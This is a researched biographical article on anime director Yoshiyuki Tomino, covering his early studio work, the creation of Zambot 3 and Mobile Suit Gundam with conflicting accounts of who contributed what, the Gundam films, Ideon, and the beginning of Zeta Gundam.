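# Yoshiyuki Tomino: his career from Mushi Production to Gundam and after

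## How did Tomino become a director of robot shows?

Yoshiyuki Tomino (born 5 November 1941) is a Japanese animation director, novelist and lyricist, best known for creating *Mobile Suit Gundam* (1979), a television series that led to a long-running franchise of sequels, films and merchandise. He has worked in television animation since 1964. He started working on giant robot shows in his thirties, after working on commercials and doing a great deal of freelance work. He had wanted to make live-action films but had not managed to.

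Tomino grew up in Odawara, in Kanagawa Prefecture south-west of Tokyo. His father, Kihei, had studied art at Nihon University and hoped to become a photographer, but spent the Pacific War as a chemical engineer at the Odawara arsenal, developing pressurised suits for the Zero fighter. Tomino wanted to go into aerospace engineering, but he failed the entrance examination for a technical high school and switched to the humanities. He spent his last school year studying story-writing and practising on novels. American science fiction films then led him to study in the film department of Nihon University College of Art, from which he graduated in 1964.

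Tomino's parents had moved to Odawara from Tokyo, and he never felt that he belonged there. In a 2017 interview, translated in Ultimate Mark's *Sunrise Robot Anime in Great Mechanics G*, he recalled that the people around him, even the family's landlord, called him "little boy". He said the nickname cut him off from the other children until about his first year of middle school.

### Mushi Production and the freelance years

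Tomino joined Mushi Production, the studio of the manga artist Osamu Tezuka, on 2 March 1964. A 2003 profile, translated in Gundam Unofficial's *Zambot 3 DVD Memorial Box*, gives the year as 1965, but the translator rejects this because Tomino was already directing an episode in November 1964. Filmographies that begin in 1963 probably start from the first year of *Astro Boy*, the series he worked on.

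Mushi Production had 230 employees by autumn 1964, half of them working on *Astro Boy*, and 157 more people joined between September and December, according to Animétudes' *The History of Mushi Pro* (2023). Tomino began as a production assistant and tracked other people's work. Hiroshi Wakao, who had three months' more experience, taught him to collect the bags that held the drawings for each shot, fill in the progress charts and talk to the animators. Tomino was soon drawing storyboards and writing scripts as well, and he became an episode director eight months after joining.

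A production assistant saw every stage of making a television episode. The episode director or a specialist turned the script into a storyboard, the shot-by-shot plan that settles much of the staging and pacing. Key animators drew the main poses of each movement, and in-betweeners drew the frames that joined them. Finishers traced and painted the drawings on transparent sheets called cels, and a camera crew photographed the cels over painted backgrounds, frame by frame. The storyboard stayed in use throughout. In Our Star Blazers' *Kazuyoshi Hirose interview, March 2026* (2026), Hirose describes going through storyboards with an outside finishing studio in the 1970s, pointing out which scenes needed special effects and which needed different colours because they took place at night.

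Much of an episode's cost also depended on the storyboard, so whoever drew it learned how much work a weekly schedule allowed. In an interview in Gundam Unofficial's *Zambot 3 / Daitarn 3 Chronicle*, Tomino said that ten seconds of a character talking needs only three cels. A character who runs and stops takes two storyboard frames, but if the stop has to be funny, the action takes two or three pages.

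Tomino left Mushi in 1967 for a company that made commercials, then went freelance. SF Encyclopedia's *Tomino Yoshiyuki* says he also spent time as an art lecturer and was "lured back" to animation during the recession of the early 1970s. He cannot have left animation entirely, since he is credited with directing episodes of *Yūyake Banchō* in 1968–69 and storyboarding for *Wandering Sun* in 1971.

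Storyboarding became his staple work. Simmons (2009), in *Yoshiyuki Tomino*, asked him about the rumour that he had drawn a thousand storyboards, and he answered, "Yes, I have." The figure is round, rests on his own word, and covers a career of 45 years rather than just the freelance period, but nobody seems to have offered a better count. He told Simmons that handling so many different types of story helped him when he created his own. In 2003 he said more bluntly that he had lasted because he had no preferences of his own, and that a director who had them would have been finished once he had expressed them.

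### Triton, Sunrise and the toy makers

Tomino's first series as chief director, the person who oversees a whole programme and the directors of its individual episodes, was *Triton of the Sea*. Tezuka Productions lists 27 episodes, broadcast from 1 April to 30 September 1972. Yoshinobu Nishizaki, who went on to make *Space Battleship Yamato*, produced the series, which was loosely based on a Tezuka newspaper strip. Its hero is a ten-year-old boy, the last of the Tritons, a people of Atlantis whom the Poseidons have wiped out. The story seems to be one of good against evil until viewers learn, late in the series, that the Poseidons are not simply villains. Tomino used a similar reversal in a robot show five years later.

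In the month *Triton* ended, seven former Mushi employees set up the business that became Sunrise, the studio where Tomino would do most of his best-known work. Mushi was failing. The year before, it had spent ¥800 million and earned ¥780 million, and Tezuka had resigned as president. The founders were mostly middle managers from planning, sales and production, and only one had worked as an animator. According to Gundam Unofficial's *Soeisha 1972~1976*, they each put in about ¥100,000, and the film distributor Tohokushinsha provided the other half of the capital. They divided the business into a company called Soeisha, which handled planning and sales, and Sunrise Studio, which handled production from above a coffee shop in Tokyo's Kami-Igusa district.

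Sunrise's founders had learned from Mushi that creators should stay out of management. The studio hired directors, writers and designers for one project at a time and outsourced the rest of the work. Masao Iizuka, a long-serving member of the planning office, recalled in an interview on Gundam Unofficial that the managers were the only employees. *Sleeping with Tezuka* (Schoolgirl Milky Crisis, 2021) quotes a recollection that Mushi's animators, by contrast, drew a salary whether they worked or not, and that many moonlighted for the rival studio Toei. Sunrise paid animators for what they produced. This system suited Tomino, a freelancer with a reputation for speed.

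The other half of Sunrise's method was selling toys. Merchandising had begun with *Astro Boy*, whose sponsor, the confectioner Meiji Seika, printed the hero on packets of caramels and chocolate. The British puppet series *Thunderbirds*, shown in Japan from 1966, proved that models of a show's machines would sell. Toei's *Mazinger Z* (1972), the first of the giant-robot shows, was planned around toys, and heavy zinc-alloy figures of its robot were a great success. Its many imitators also centred on a unique and nearly magical robot hero, a type fans later called the super robot. Established studios held the good time slots and the rights to popular manga, so Sunrise turned to toy makers as sponsors, which paid for programmes in order to sell goods based on them. With an original story, there was also no manga author to take a share of the royalties.

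According to Iizuka, the planners began with a robot that the sponsor could sell at a profit, then devised a world, a cast and a rough story, which the director and scriptwriters developed. The broadcast schedule also suited toy sales. Broadcasters bought series in cours, blocks of about 13 weekly episodes, and commonly ordered two at first. Sunrise's planning chief, Eiji Yamaura, explained that with a two-cour series beginning in October, the sponsor could release cheap toys first and hold the expensive ones for Christmas and the New Year. A director therefore had roughly half a year to work with a robot he had not chosen, and he had to show it transforming or combining. The character designer Yoshikazu Yasuhiko remembered that robot-show sponsors did not otherwise interfere in the story at all.

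*Reideen the Brave* (1975) was Tomino's first robot series, but he directed only about the first half, 25 or 26 episodes depending on the filmography. According to Yamaura's account in the *Chronicle* on Gundam Unofficial, the studio made about five episodes before it had a broadcaster. When the network NET (now TV Asahi) took the show, its producer brought a "very forceful data-based attitude" about children's programmes. The series changed course after the fifth episode, and Tomino stepped down midway. According to a production history in the same book, he was forced out. Yamaura was giving the studio's side of the dispute almost thirty years later, and he didn't specify exactly what the network objected to. He did say that the first five episodes had rated very well, and that the studio's failure to protect Tomino was one reason its staff began to want a company with more autonomy.

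Tadao Nagahama, a director who liked entertaining action, took over the second half. That same year, Tomino took over another director's series, *Star of La Seine*, for its last 13 episodes. He then worked under Nagahama on the robot shows *Com-Battler V* and *Voltes V*, which Sunrise made as a subcontractor for Toei. In 2017 he spoke of Nagahama with respect and said he had learned from him that what counts in drama is how it looks to an ordinary person. But he also said he had seen a trap in the Toei formula. If the staff changed only the names of the enemies and the finishing moves, children might watch forever, but the staff would never get out.

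### Zambot 3 and Daitarn 3

*Super Machine Zambot 3* was the first series Sunrise created on its own account. The studio had separated from Tohokushinsha at the end of 1976 and become Nippon Sunrise. Kiyomi Numoto, one of the studio's seven founders, had left for the toy company Takara, and he introduced his old colleagues to Clover, a smaller toy maker that wanted to sponsor a show. Nagoya TV broadcast the series on Saturdays at 5.30 p.m., when stations usually showed repeats. It ran for 23 episodes from 8 October 1977 to 25 March 1978.

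Tomino was the last of the main staff to join, in June 1977. He said he took the job with his future career in mind, and he dropped another chief director's post that he had accepted three days earlier. Yamaura and the scriptwriter Yoshitake Suzuki had already worked out the robot, the characters and the premise. "None of the plan's essentials were my idea," Tomino said in the *Chronicle*. In the story, the Jin family are descended from aliens who fled to Earth when the Gaizok destroyed their planet, and they fight the Gaizok with three machines that combine into one. Suzuki's proposal even included the discovery that the real enemy is a giant computer.

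Tomino reversed the premise by making the public hate the heroes. The battles wreck towns, and the people who have to flee turn their anger on the Jin family, reasoning that the Gaizok attack because the Jin are there. The production history in the *Chronicle* attributes both this persecution and the reversal of good and evil towards the end to Tomino, and says the studio gave him a share of the "original story" credit because his changes were so substantial. This fits Suzuki's recollection that he and Yamaura had imagined a family for whom fighting was part of daily life, with a grandparent drinking tea in the middle of it.

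Tomino called his theme "breaking the patterns" of the giant-robot show. He reasoned that such a weapon fighting inside Japan would cause disasters, which no earlier series had shown. He also thought it wrong that allies and regular characters should always survive a war. He believed in this realism, but he acknowledged that it also helped him cope with a small budget. Sunrise had put its best people on the Toei jobs, and *Zambot 3* had no animation director, the supervisor who keeps the drawing consistent. Yasuhiko, who designed the characters, was so annoyed by this that he refused to watch the show. Unfamiliar situations led to longer dialogue, which meant fewer drawings for action scenes, and a strong story might make up for weak pictures. Tomino also thought that a show unlike Toei's would sell more toys.

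The best-remembered episodes are about the human bombs. The Gaizok turn ordinary people into living explosives, including friends of the young hero Kappei, and he cannot save them by destroying that week's monster. In the 2003 interview on Gundam Unofficial, Tomino said he had come to think, some twenty years after the Pacific War, that children watching cartoons might only ever understand war through film, and that adults should stop lying to them by making it look clean. "There's no such thing as a clean war," he said. Sunrise's managers objected. By his account, the whole dispute consisted of one of them saying "You're terrible, Tomi-chan" and Tomino agreeing. At 61, he conceded that he had gone slightly too far and might tone down the expression a little, though he would still show people dying. Even Suzuki, his co-author, said he would not have done anything so extreme.

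In the last episodes the family goes into space, and most of them die. The grandparents' generation dies first, and the father dies just before the final episode, protecting his wife. Tomino insisted that the order was deliberate. He argued that among living things the oldest die first, and that the old have a duty to go quietly and let the young build their own era. The *Chronicle*'s production history describes the closing theme as a question about an Earth whose people hate one another and do not try to understand each other's pain: "Is there any reason they should exist in this universe?" The Jin family defeats the invader without settling that question, and for much of the series the people they were defending had behaved as enemies. Tomino said he did not want to teach children that rage and a defeated monster resolve everything, and he thought the human bombs kept the epilogue, which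 returns to the theme of family, from seeming too convenient.

The interviewer in 2017 compared the Gaizok attacks in the series to the air raids of the Pacific War, and saw Tomino's childhood reflected in a family whose neighbours reject it. Tomino partly agreed. He said he could not help depicting Japanese people and could only make works from what was within himself, but that he had not been aware of doing so at the time. He did not take "the theme is the Japanese" as a compliment, because he thought anime needed a broader scope.

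Accounts of how well the show did seem to conflict. The studio history in Gundam Unofficial's *Super Robot Generation* reports ratings and toy sales good enough for Sunrise to add an extra episode, the twentieth, at short notice. Tomino spoke in 2003 of the show's "generally poor reputation" and in 2017 called it a crushing defeat. He may have been judging its quality rather than its commercial results, since he also called the animation terrible and the cutting pretty bad. He drew the storyboards for nine episodes himself, under the pen name Minoru Yokitani. He had also planned the series so that its main episodes would make a two-hour film. Around the time of his next show, he spliced them together as a test and got about three hours. Nobody wanted the film, but the exercise proved useful when *Gundam* went to cinemas.

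Fans nicknamed him *Minagoroshi no Tomino*, or "Kill 'Em All Tomino", a name usually traced to *Zambot 3*. SF Encyclopedia calls it an "affectionate jibe" and attributes it to this series and later ones with similar endings. The name fits a few famous finales, including that of *Space Runaway Ideon* (1980–81), better than it fits his work as a whole. Most of the leading characters survive in a number of his series, and "all" is an exaggeration even for *Zambot 3*. An interviewer remarked in 2003 that every character in it dies, but Tomino's own summary was that most of the family end up dead.

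Tomino's next series was a comedy, *The Unchallengeable Daitarn 3* (June 1978 to March 1979, 40 episodes). Clover had already begun making the moulds for the toy when Sunrise offered him the series, and he took it as a change from *Zambot 3*, which he was disgusted at having made too serious. Its hero, Banjo Haran, is a suave adventurer like James Bond. Kenichi Matsuzaki, who wrote his first scripts for the show, told the magazine translated by Ultimate Mark that Tomino's briefing on the 120-metre robot amounted to "It comes when you call it!" Tomino thought the rest of the staff were so bad at jokes that he had to supply them all himself, which wore him out. He still gave the direction almost 80 points out of 100. His favourite episode was the tenth, which he said only people who love films would understand. He murmured "I really wanted to make movies..." when he watched it at home on video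 more than ten years later.

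## How was Mobile Suit Gundam made, and how much of it was Tomino's?

Sunrise began planning its next original series around June 1978, as *Daitarn 3* began airing. *Mobile Suit Gundam* ran from 7 April 1979 to 26 January 1980 in the same Saturday slot on Nagoya TV, with Clover again as sponsor. The series follows a war between the Earth Federation and the Principality of Zeon, a nation of space colonists who want independence. When Zeon raids his home, fifteen-year-old Amuro Ray climbs into the Gundam, an experimental Federation war machine, and escapes with other young refugees on the warship White Base. Char Aznable, a masked Zeon officer, pursues them. The credits name Tomino as chief director and give the original story to him and "Hajime Yatate", a pen name that Sunrise's planning office shared.

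### From Freedom Fighter to Gundam

The planners wanted a series that would make the studio famous. Gundam Unofficial's *Mobile Suit Gundam*, a production history, quotes Iizuka's complaint that Sunrise was "just scraping by" from one toy show to the next while Clover grew rich enough to build new headquarters. *Space Battleship Yamato* had drawn poor television ratings, but older viewers loved it, and a film version became a great hit in 1977. In an interview in Gundam Unofficial's *Gundam Age*, Yamaura said his office had studied *Yamato* and concluded that 300,000 to 400,000 passionate fans would be enough for a decent business.

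Iizuka thought *Yamato*'s one flaw was that nearly everybody on board was an old man or a career soldier. He proposed a space version of Jules Verne's *Two Years' Vacation* (1888), in which fifteen boys have to survive on a desert island. His model for the hero was Jacques, a boy whose prank sets their ship adrift and who becomes withdrawn from guilt, though a 1998 interview credits Tomino with that choice. Yamaura then recruited the scriptwriter Hiroyuki Hoshiyama, and the three of them drafted a proposal called *Freedom Fighter*. Hoshiyama remembered Yamaura pitching it as yet another robot show, but Iizuka remembered a story about a space carrier, with no robots. The surviving designs from July 1978 support Iizuka's account, as they show a mothership and its fighter craft.

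Tomino and Yasuhiko, who would again design the characters, joined the meetings that summer. Yasuhiko recalled everyone lounging in a small apartment room, exchanging ideas that nobody could summarise, until Tomino offered to put something together. He wrote a memo of more than 30 pages.

At the end of August, Clover's president visited Sunrise, told Yamaura that a toy of the mothership, "this wooden horse-looking thing", would make no money, and asked for a robot. Tomino wrote a memo called "Gunboy Approach" on 28 August and finished a full proposal, *Space Combat Team Gunboy*, on 8 September. The name came from the robots' beam guns, which the staff thought more plausible than the flying fists of earlier shows. The heroes were still fighting aliens in a distant star system.

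Tomino dropped the aliens in a memo of 10 October. He thought they did not suit the theme and that there were already too many alien invasion stories, so the enemy became human beings from colonies around the Earth. This was the most important decision of the planning, because it let the series show people on both sides from the beginning, whereas *Zambot 3* had upset its viewers' idea of good and evil near the end. Tomino told Andrew Osmond in 2015 that war brings together millions of people who each believe in the justice of their own side, and that he had not wanted to steer children towards an ideology.

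The title took longer. *Gunboy* became *Gunvoy*, after the American film *Convoy*, and then Yamaura asked for something as strong as Mandom, a men's cosmetics brand that Charles Bronson advertised. The planners went back to the last syllable of "freedom" and spelled it "dam", to suggest a barrier protecting the Earth. They settled on *Mobile Suit Gundam* on 25 December. Tomino's setting notes of 6 January 1979, translated in Gundam Unofficial's *World Building*, include the fictional calendar, the Universal Century, and nearly all the final names. They give the overall theme as "freedom and duty" and the target audience as "children in general", though the planners hoped for older fans.

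### Why the robot was 18 metres tall

Sunrise at first imagined the robots as much smaller suits, about 2.5 metres tall, like the infantry's powered armour in Robert Heinlein's novel *Starship Troopers* (1959). Both Yamaura and Iizuka credited the suggestion to Haruka Takachiho of Studio Nue, a group of science fiction writers and designers. Takachiho denied it in a 2017 interview in Gundam Unofficial's *Sunrise Robot Anime in Great Mechanics*, saying he had only lent Yamaura the book, long before the planning began. All three agree that he gave Yamaura the book, but they disagree about when he did so and whether he meant it for this show.

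A 2.5-metre robot would not impress children, and Iizuka said the planners simply went back to the 18 metres of *Mazinger Z*. In a 1998 interview in Gundam Unofficial's *Gundam Memorial Box*, however, Tomino said he had proposed about 20 metres when rival robots stood over 100, and Yamaura had pressed him for something bigger. Tomino drew a chart with a human figure beside the robot to help Yamaura persuade the sponsors.

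The new height caused a problem because much of the action was to take place in space stations, and an 18-metre machine would not fit inside one. Iizuka searched bookshops until he found a children's book on space that described the colonies proposed by the American physicist Gerard K. O'Neill, giant rotating cylinders with people living on the inner wall. The art director, Mitsuki Nakamura, already owned Western books on the subject and drew the designs. In Tomino's notes, each cylinder is 32 kilometres long and 6.3 kilometres across and houses 36 million people. Between 36 and 40 cylinders make up a "Side", with about 1.3 billion inhabitants. Zeon is one of these Sides, so the colonies also gave the story a plausible enemy state.

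The notes also explain why anybody would fight in such machines. Clouds of "Minovsky particles" block radar and long-range radio, which forces armies to fight within sight of each other, much as at the start of the Second World War. A beam cannon needs five seconds to recharge between shots. The machines are called mobile suits, and Zeon's standard model, the Zaku, is a mass-produced weapon that its enemies can destroy in large numbers. Fans later used the term "real robot" for this approach, which treated the machines as military equipment, with manufacturers, supply lines and successor models, and made the story about the people who had to use them.

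*Gundam* kept parts of the older formula. An article from June 1981, translated in Wave Motion Cannon's *A reappraisal! 'Gundam' as a robot anime* (2016), pointed out that the Gundam assembles itself in mid-air and receives upgrades, that its five main pilots match the usual robot team, and that several enemy machines appear in only one episode each. Tomino still called the series "heresy" because the robots were not especially strong. Yamaura conceded that machines 18 metres tall would be "totally useless" as weapons because they would be too easy to hit.

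### Who contributed what

Tomino's colleagues gave him the largest share of the credit. Yamaura said that many people had supplied ideas but Tomino created the world by choosing among them. Yasuhiko, who had helped launch the plan, said, "I think Gundam ultimately belongs to Mr. Tomino." Tomino insisted that he was "not an idea man" and gave the praise to Yasuhiko's characters. The production record suggests that Tomino's authorship lay mainly in selecting and staging material, which would make these statements compatible.

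Tomino drew or shared the storyboards for 26 of the 43 episodes, and the first episode shows how much he could change a script at that stage. Hoshiyama's script opened with a mission briefing and a launch, and explained the conflict in an orderly way. Tomino's storyboard begins with a short prologue in which a narrator describes the war and a space colony falls on the Earth. He discussed that image at length with Nakamura, and they decided the colony should fall in one piece so that viewers would grasp its size. Then Zakus slip into Amuro's home colony. The first minute and a half has only two brief lines of dialogue and no music, just the sounds of machinery and eerie breathing. The Zakus could be soldiers in armour until human pilots climb out of their chests, revealing how big the machines are. Yamaura said "we" cut the explanations, so that decision may have been joint, but he credited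 Tomino with the idea of showing carnage from the start.

Tomino also rewrote his scriptwriters' lines. In an interview shortly after the broadcast ended, he said that he checked all the dialogue and put it "in my own language", and that the writers probably hated him for it (Gundam Unofficial, *Mobile Suit Gundam in Animage*).

Char's mask, though, was Yasuhiko's invention. Tomino had been imagining a fairly serious war story and was dismayed when Yasuhiko brought in drawings of masked villains. But a masked man needed a past, so Char became the orphaned son of Zeon's founder, out for revenge on the Zabi family that had taken over the state. Tomino recalled making Sayla, a White Base crew member, Char's sister only after he had started on the storyboards. The January notes fit his memory, since they list Sayla as the founder's daughter but do not connect her with Char.

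The writers devised much of the story between episodes 7 and 21. In *Production Reference*, Tomino (2013) recalled searching his storeroom for his outline of these episodes before remembering that he had been too busy with storyboards and production to write one. He hadn't come up with Amuro's desertion or the Federation officer Matilda, and he was furious at the time because he couldn't see how to connect such episodes to the main plot. He also didn't create Ramba Ral, a Zeon veteran who fights partly to secure his men's livelihoods, or Ral's partner Hamon, though he wrote that they would be his ideal man and woman until he died. His part was to dramatise the couple and fit them into a single story about the White Base.

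Tomino did make additions, sometimes quietly. When Amuro visits his mother in episode 13, Tomino put a man in the background to show that she was living with someone, and hoped the writer would not complain about the change to the script. Ryoji Fujiwara is credited with that episode's storyboard, so the credits are a poor guide to who thought of what.

Kunio Okawara designed the machines, though Yasuhiko redrew the Gundam's face and proportions. Yasuhiko wanted it all white, but the sponsors insisted on the usual red, blue and yellow, so he limited those colours to a few conspicuous places. Clover had no plans to sell enemy robots, so Okawara was free to base the Zaku on German soldiers of the Second World War. Tomino asked only that the enemy machines have one eye. Later in the year Okawara was working on four shows at once, and Tomino sent him detailed sketches to clean up. From episode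 26, nearly all the new machines began as Tomino's drawings. Okawara complained soon afterwards that this had blurred his distinction between angular Federation machines and curved Zeon ones. By 1998 he was grateful, and said that the stranger machines would never have existed without the sketches.

The idea most clearly Tomino's is the Newtype, a person whose awareness has widened enough to sense other minds directly. Yamaura said there were no Newtypes in the planning stages, and Yasuhiko said he might have left the project if he had heard of them. But Tomino's memo of 5 November 1978 discusses introducing "espers", or psychics, so he had begun thinking along these lines earlier than they remembered. In October 1979 he explained that he was avoiding the word "esper" because he wanted to suggest that all of humanity could change, not just a gifted few.

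Broadcasters also influenced the series. In a conversation with Tomino published in 1981, Isao Takahata, who later co-founded Studio Ghibli, said he found it strange that a story about a world federation included only Japanese and Europeans. He argued that leaving other people out implied that racial problems had never been solved. Tomino answered that television codes made the subject impossible. He had intended Ryu Jose, one of the White Base's pilots, to be Black, and he recalled stations telling Mushi Production not to show Black people in *Jungle Emperor*, a series set in Africa. Takahata replied that *Cyborg 009* had included Black people without trouble.

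Tomino had some reason to fear the stations, since one had already vetoed a scar on Char's forehead in case it offended disabled viewers. But the codes do not fully explain the make-up of the cast. When Takahata asked whether the staff had ever discussed it in these terms, Tomino said they had not, and called that "a failure on our part".

### Cancellation

*Gundam* began with the usual order for two cours, or about 26 episodes. Ratings were mediocre and toys sold badly, so the sponsors and stations asked for a new enemy machine every week. Yasuhiko was furious and said it would be better to stop at episode 26 and start a different programme. Iizuka calmed him by arguing that real armies also try out weapons and abandon them. Clover also wanted the Gundam to have add-on parts it could sell. On 2 June 1979 Tomino outlined the story up to episode 52, a full year. Wataru Sekioka, Nagoya TV's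 producer, had meanwhile noticed that viewers were drawing Char on their postcards, and he told Tomino that Char was the one character he could not kill.

Clover, the sponsor, withdrew before the year was out. Most accounts blame the ratings, but Sekioka disputed this in 1999. He put them at about 2 to 3 per cent in Tokyo and 25 per cent in Nagoya, and said that his station had been content and that Clover withdrew because its toys were not selling. He was recalling, twenty years later, a decision he had taken part in. But his two figures do not contradict each other, and a show could do well in Nagoya and still fail to sell toys nationally.

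Accounts also differ on why the series ran for 43 episodes. Sekioka said he had advised Clover to continue until January, when the season for New Year presents ended. Yoshie Kawahara, who worked in Sunrise's planning office, recalled that the sponsors first cut the series to 39 episodes and then added four when a boxed set with the new parts, released in September, sold unexpectedly well. An interview from 8 October 1979, in Gundam Unofficial's *Animec Vol.8*, favours her version, because Tomino said in it that the series would last "three cours and one month", which is 39 episodes plus about four.

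The production assistant Masuo Ueda remembered Tomino returning miserably from a meeting to announce the cancellation. The exhausted staff cheered, which depressed him even more. Then, on 7 October, Yasuhiko collapsed. He usually corrected the drawings for every other episode himself, but had decided to do more as the end approached. He thought he was having a heart attack, but doctors found pleurisy, and he spent five months in hospital. Tomino drew some of the key animation for the remaining episodes and later called his own artwork terrible. Yasuhiko watched those episodes from his hospital bed with the sheet pulled over his head.

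The last scene also changed late in production. It was going to show the crew staring in a daze at an exploding fortress, but the animators objected that this meant very little. Tomino asked for an hour to think, then decided to show Amuro's abandoned fighter drifting away into space. In 2013 he wrote that the cancellation had helped, because it forced him to condense a long-winded plan into a good ending. Working on the 52-episode outline had only convinced him that he could not create new characters.

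### Model kits, Shinjuku and the films

By August 1979 teenagers were writing to Sunrise to ask for plastic model kits. Clover made only die-cast toys and refused, so Yamaura approached Bandai, which released its first Gundam kit in July 1980. Iizuka thought the early models were lanky and lifeless. Hobbyists thickened them with putty and built battle scenes for the model magazines. Bandai learned from their work, and the improved kits became a craze. The weekly enemy machines that had so angered Yasuhiko gave Bandai a large range of kits to sell.

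Music sales had already pointed to an older audience. The first soundtrack album sold a little over 10,000 copies, and Tomino complained that its cover was childish. The second came out in November 1979 with a cover painting by Yasuhiko, and its producer recalled selling 100,000 copies overnight. The first of Tomino's three *Gundam* novels came out the same month, and he completed the trilogy in March 1981. The novels soon depart from the television plot, and Amuro dies in the final battle. Tomino later said he would have spared him if he had known there would be another series.

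Within weeks of the last episode, Tomino was describing a four-part film version that would run ten and a half hours, which he admitted he would not go to see himself. He despised compilation films (cinema features edited from television episodes) that squeezed a whole series into two hours. The distributor Shochiku approached Sunrise soon afterwards. Tomino said he "lied to Shochiku", because he already knew that one film could cover only about 13 episodes. The first film was titled just *Mobile Suit Gundam* because he had not been promised a second.

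A production diary in Gundam Unofficial's *Roman Album Extra 42* records how Tomino shortened the film. He delivered the script on 8 September 1980, and eight days later the staff watched a silent cut of two hours and 40 minutes. Gaps left for new scenes brought the running time to more than three hours. Tomino and his editor then removed about 40 minutes of story in roughly four days, while colleagues lobbied him to keep their favourite episodes. Yasuhiko, now recovered, drew the new animation, which made up about 15 per cent of the film.

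On 22 February 1981, three weeks before the opening, fans gathered outside Shinjuku station in Tokyo for a publicity event called the "Anime New Century Declaration". The free posters were gone by 10 a.m. Schoolgirl Milky Crisis' *The Day Anime Changed* (2024) reports Tomino's estimate of nearly 15,000 people by midday, while Scrmbl's *The Mobile Suit Gundam Revival* gives about 20,000. Demonstrations around the station were illegal, and Tomino worried that an injury would turn the press against anime. Two fans dressed as Char and the Newtype Lalah Sune hurried through a declaration of a new century of animation, and the crowd dispersed. According to All the Anime's *The Day Anime Changed*, Tomino cheerfully agreed later that year that the event had been good publicity. The two costumed fans eventually married, with Tomino and his wife as official matchmakers.

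The film opened on 14 March. The night before, more than 10,000 people queued around one Shinjuku cinema, some of whom had been waiting for a week, according to a report from the time in Wave Motion Cannon's *Yoshiyuki Tomino and Yoshikazu Yasuhiko Discuss Gundam* (2016). Shochiku's producer remembered the film earning the distributor almost a billion yen, close to what its most dependable live-action series earned. Sunrise made the second film, *Soldiers of Sorrow*, in four months and released it on 11 July.

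For the third, *Encounters in Space*, Yasuhiko set out to replace the episodes he had been unable to supervise. About 1,000 new shots were planned, but he kept redrawing others that were scheduled for reuse, and the total reached about 1,300, roughly half the film. It opened on 13 March 1982. Tomino's storyboard for the closing scene ends with the English message "The next is... in expectation of your heart."

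## What did Tomino make after the first Gundam?

*Space Runaway Ideon* began on Tokyo Channel 12 on 8 May 1980, just over three months after *Gundam* ended, and Tomino worked on it alongside the *Gundam* films. The story is set in 2300, when archaeologists from Earth have dug up a spaceship and three enormous vehicles on the colony planet Solo. The vehicles combine into a giant robot, the Ideon. The Buff Clan, a human-like people, arrive in search of the Ide, an infinite power that, according to legend, saved their ancestors. The Ide powers both the robot and the ship, but neither people understands what activates it.

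The war starts by mistake after Karala, the daughter of the Buff Clan's military commander, flies down to Solo against orders. The soldiers sent after her lose sight of her, assume the colonists have attacked her, and open fire. The surviving colonists escape in the ship with Karala on board, and Earth refuses to take them in. The Ideon becomes more powerful as the battles get worse, especially when children are in danger, so every attack meant to stop it makes it a greater threat.

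The broadcast ended early, after 39 episodes, on 30 January 1981. In the last episode, Karala tells her father, Doba, that she is pregnant by Bes, an officer from Solo. The child could have united the two peoples, but Doba vows to hunt her down. The Ide then wipes out both sides.

Two films opened together on 10 July 1982. *A Contact* condensed the earlier episodes, and *Be Invoked* showed what the broadcast had skipped. In the second film, Harulu decides that her sister Karala's unborn child is bringing out the Ide's power, and shoots Karala in the face. Sheryl, a linguist on the ship who has lost her sister and the man she loved, gets drunk and carries a small child onto the deck during a battle to provoke the Ide into protecting him. Meteorites kill everyone on Earth and on the Buff Clan's home planet, leaving neither side anything to defend. Doba keeps attacking out of anger over his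 daughters until his own soldiers kill him. His fleet's largest weapon destroys the ship, and the final blast destroys the universe. The souls of the dead then follow Karala's child to a new planet much like Earth.

The Ide does interfere by moving Karala to her father's flagship, apparently to make the two meet, but it doesn't decide how Doba answers her. One could argue that the characters never had much freedom, but the film repeatedly gives them a reason to stop, and they respond with grief, family honour or fear.

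When Simmons reminded Tomino in 2009 that he had recently called this ending hopeful, Tomino said it was "still just a hopeless ending", because he had not yet understood what fantasy could do. *Ideon* did poorly commercially, though readers of the magazine *Animage* voted it the best anime of the second half of 1980. Masahiko Minami, who later produced *Cowboy Bebop*, recalled in Gundam Unofficial's *Gundam Great Complete Works Part II* that his interest in anime began when he saw the film at the cinema where he worked as a student.

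Tomino then made a new robot series every year. *Combat Mecha Xabungle* (1982) was a comic western on a desert planet, *Aura Battler Dunbine* (1983) sent its pilots to a medieval fantasy world, and *Heavy Metal L-Gaim* (1984) was a space adventure with designs by the newcomer Mamoru Nagano.

### Zeta Gundam and the attempt at a "light" sequel

Tomino started planning another *Gundam* before anyone asked him to. In a conversation from November 1993, translated in Gundam Unofficial's *Z Gundam Memorial Box*, he told the director Hideaki Anno that by autumn 1983 he already expected *Gundam* to return and to continue indefinitely as a business. He called *L-Gaim*, which had not yet aired at that point, partly "a sacrificial throwaway". By February 1984 he was serious about the new series, *Z Gundam*, which began the week after *L-Gaim* ended.

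*Mobile Suit Zeta Gundam* ran for 50 episodes from 2 March 1985 to 22 February 1986. It is set seven years after the first war, when an elite Federation force called the Titans is oppressing the space colonies. Char has joined the rebels under a false name, and Amuro is ashamed of having done nothing since the war. The new hero, Kamille Bidan, is an angry teenager whom Tomino named after Camille Claudel, a sculptor who worked with Auguste Rodin and spent decades in mental hospitals. Tomino confirmed that her life had influenced the last episode, in which Kamille has a mental breakdown. When people told him that a robot show couldn't end like that, he answered that this was why he had done it.

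He also wanted new people. Kunio Okawara handed most of the machine design to the much younger Kazumi Fujita, while Yoshikazu Yasuhiko designed the characters with hardly any meetings. When Yasuhiko tried to discuss Kamille in depth, Tomino said, "It's fine, because I understand it." The producer, Kenji Uchida, recalled in an interview on Ultimate Mark that the studio hoped to attract viewers of 15 or 16 and younger, and chose transforming robots partly for them. Stations, sponsors and advertising agencies made requests all year, and he said they would ask him to carry out at least two out of every ten.

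The plot of Zeta Gundam is notoriously hard to follow. According to the scriptwriter Akinori Endo, Tomino refused to write an overall outline because working from one would be rigid and no fun. When Endo asked about a new machine called the Psycho Gundam, people could tell him only that it was a big Gundam. Tomino admitted to Anno that the later conflicts were probably never resolved. He thought that Four Murasame, a girl who appears in only a few episodes, had absorbed everything he wanted to do with Kamille, who "fell apart" after her.

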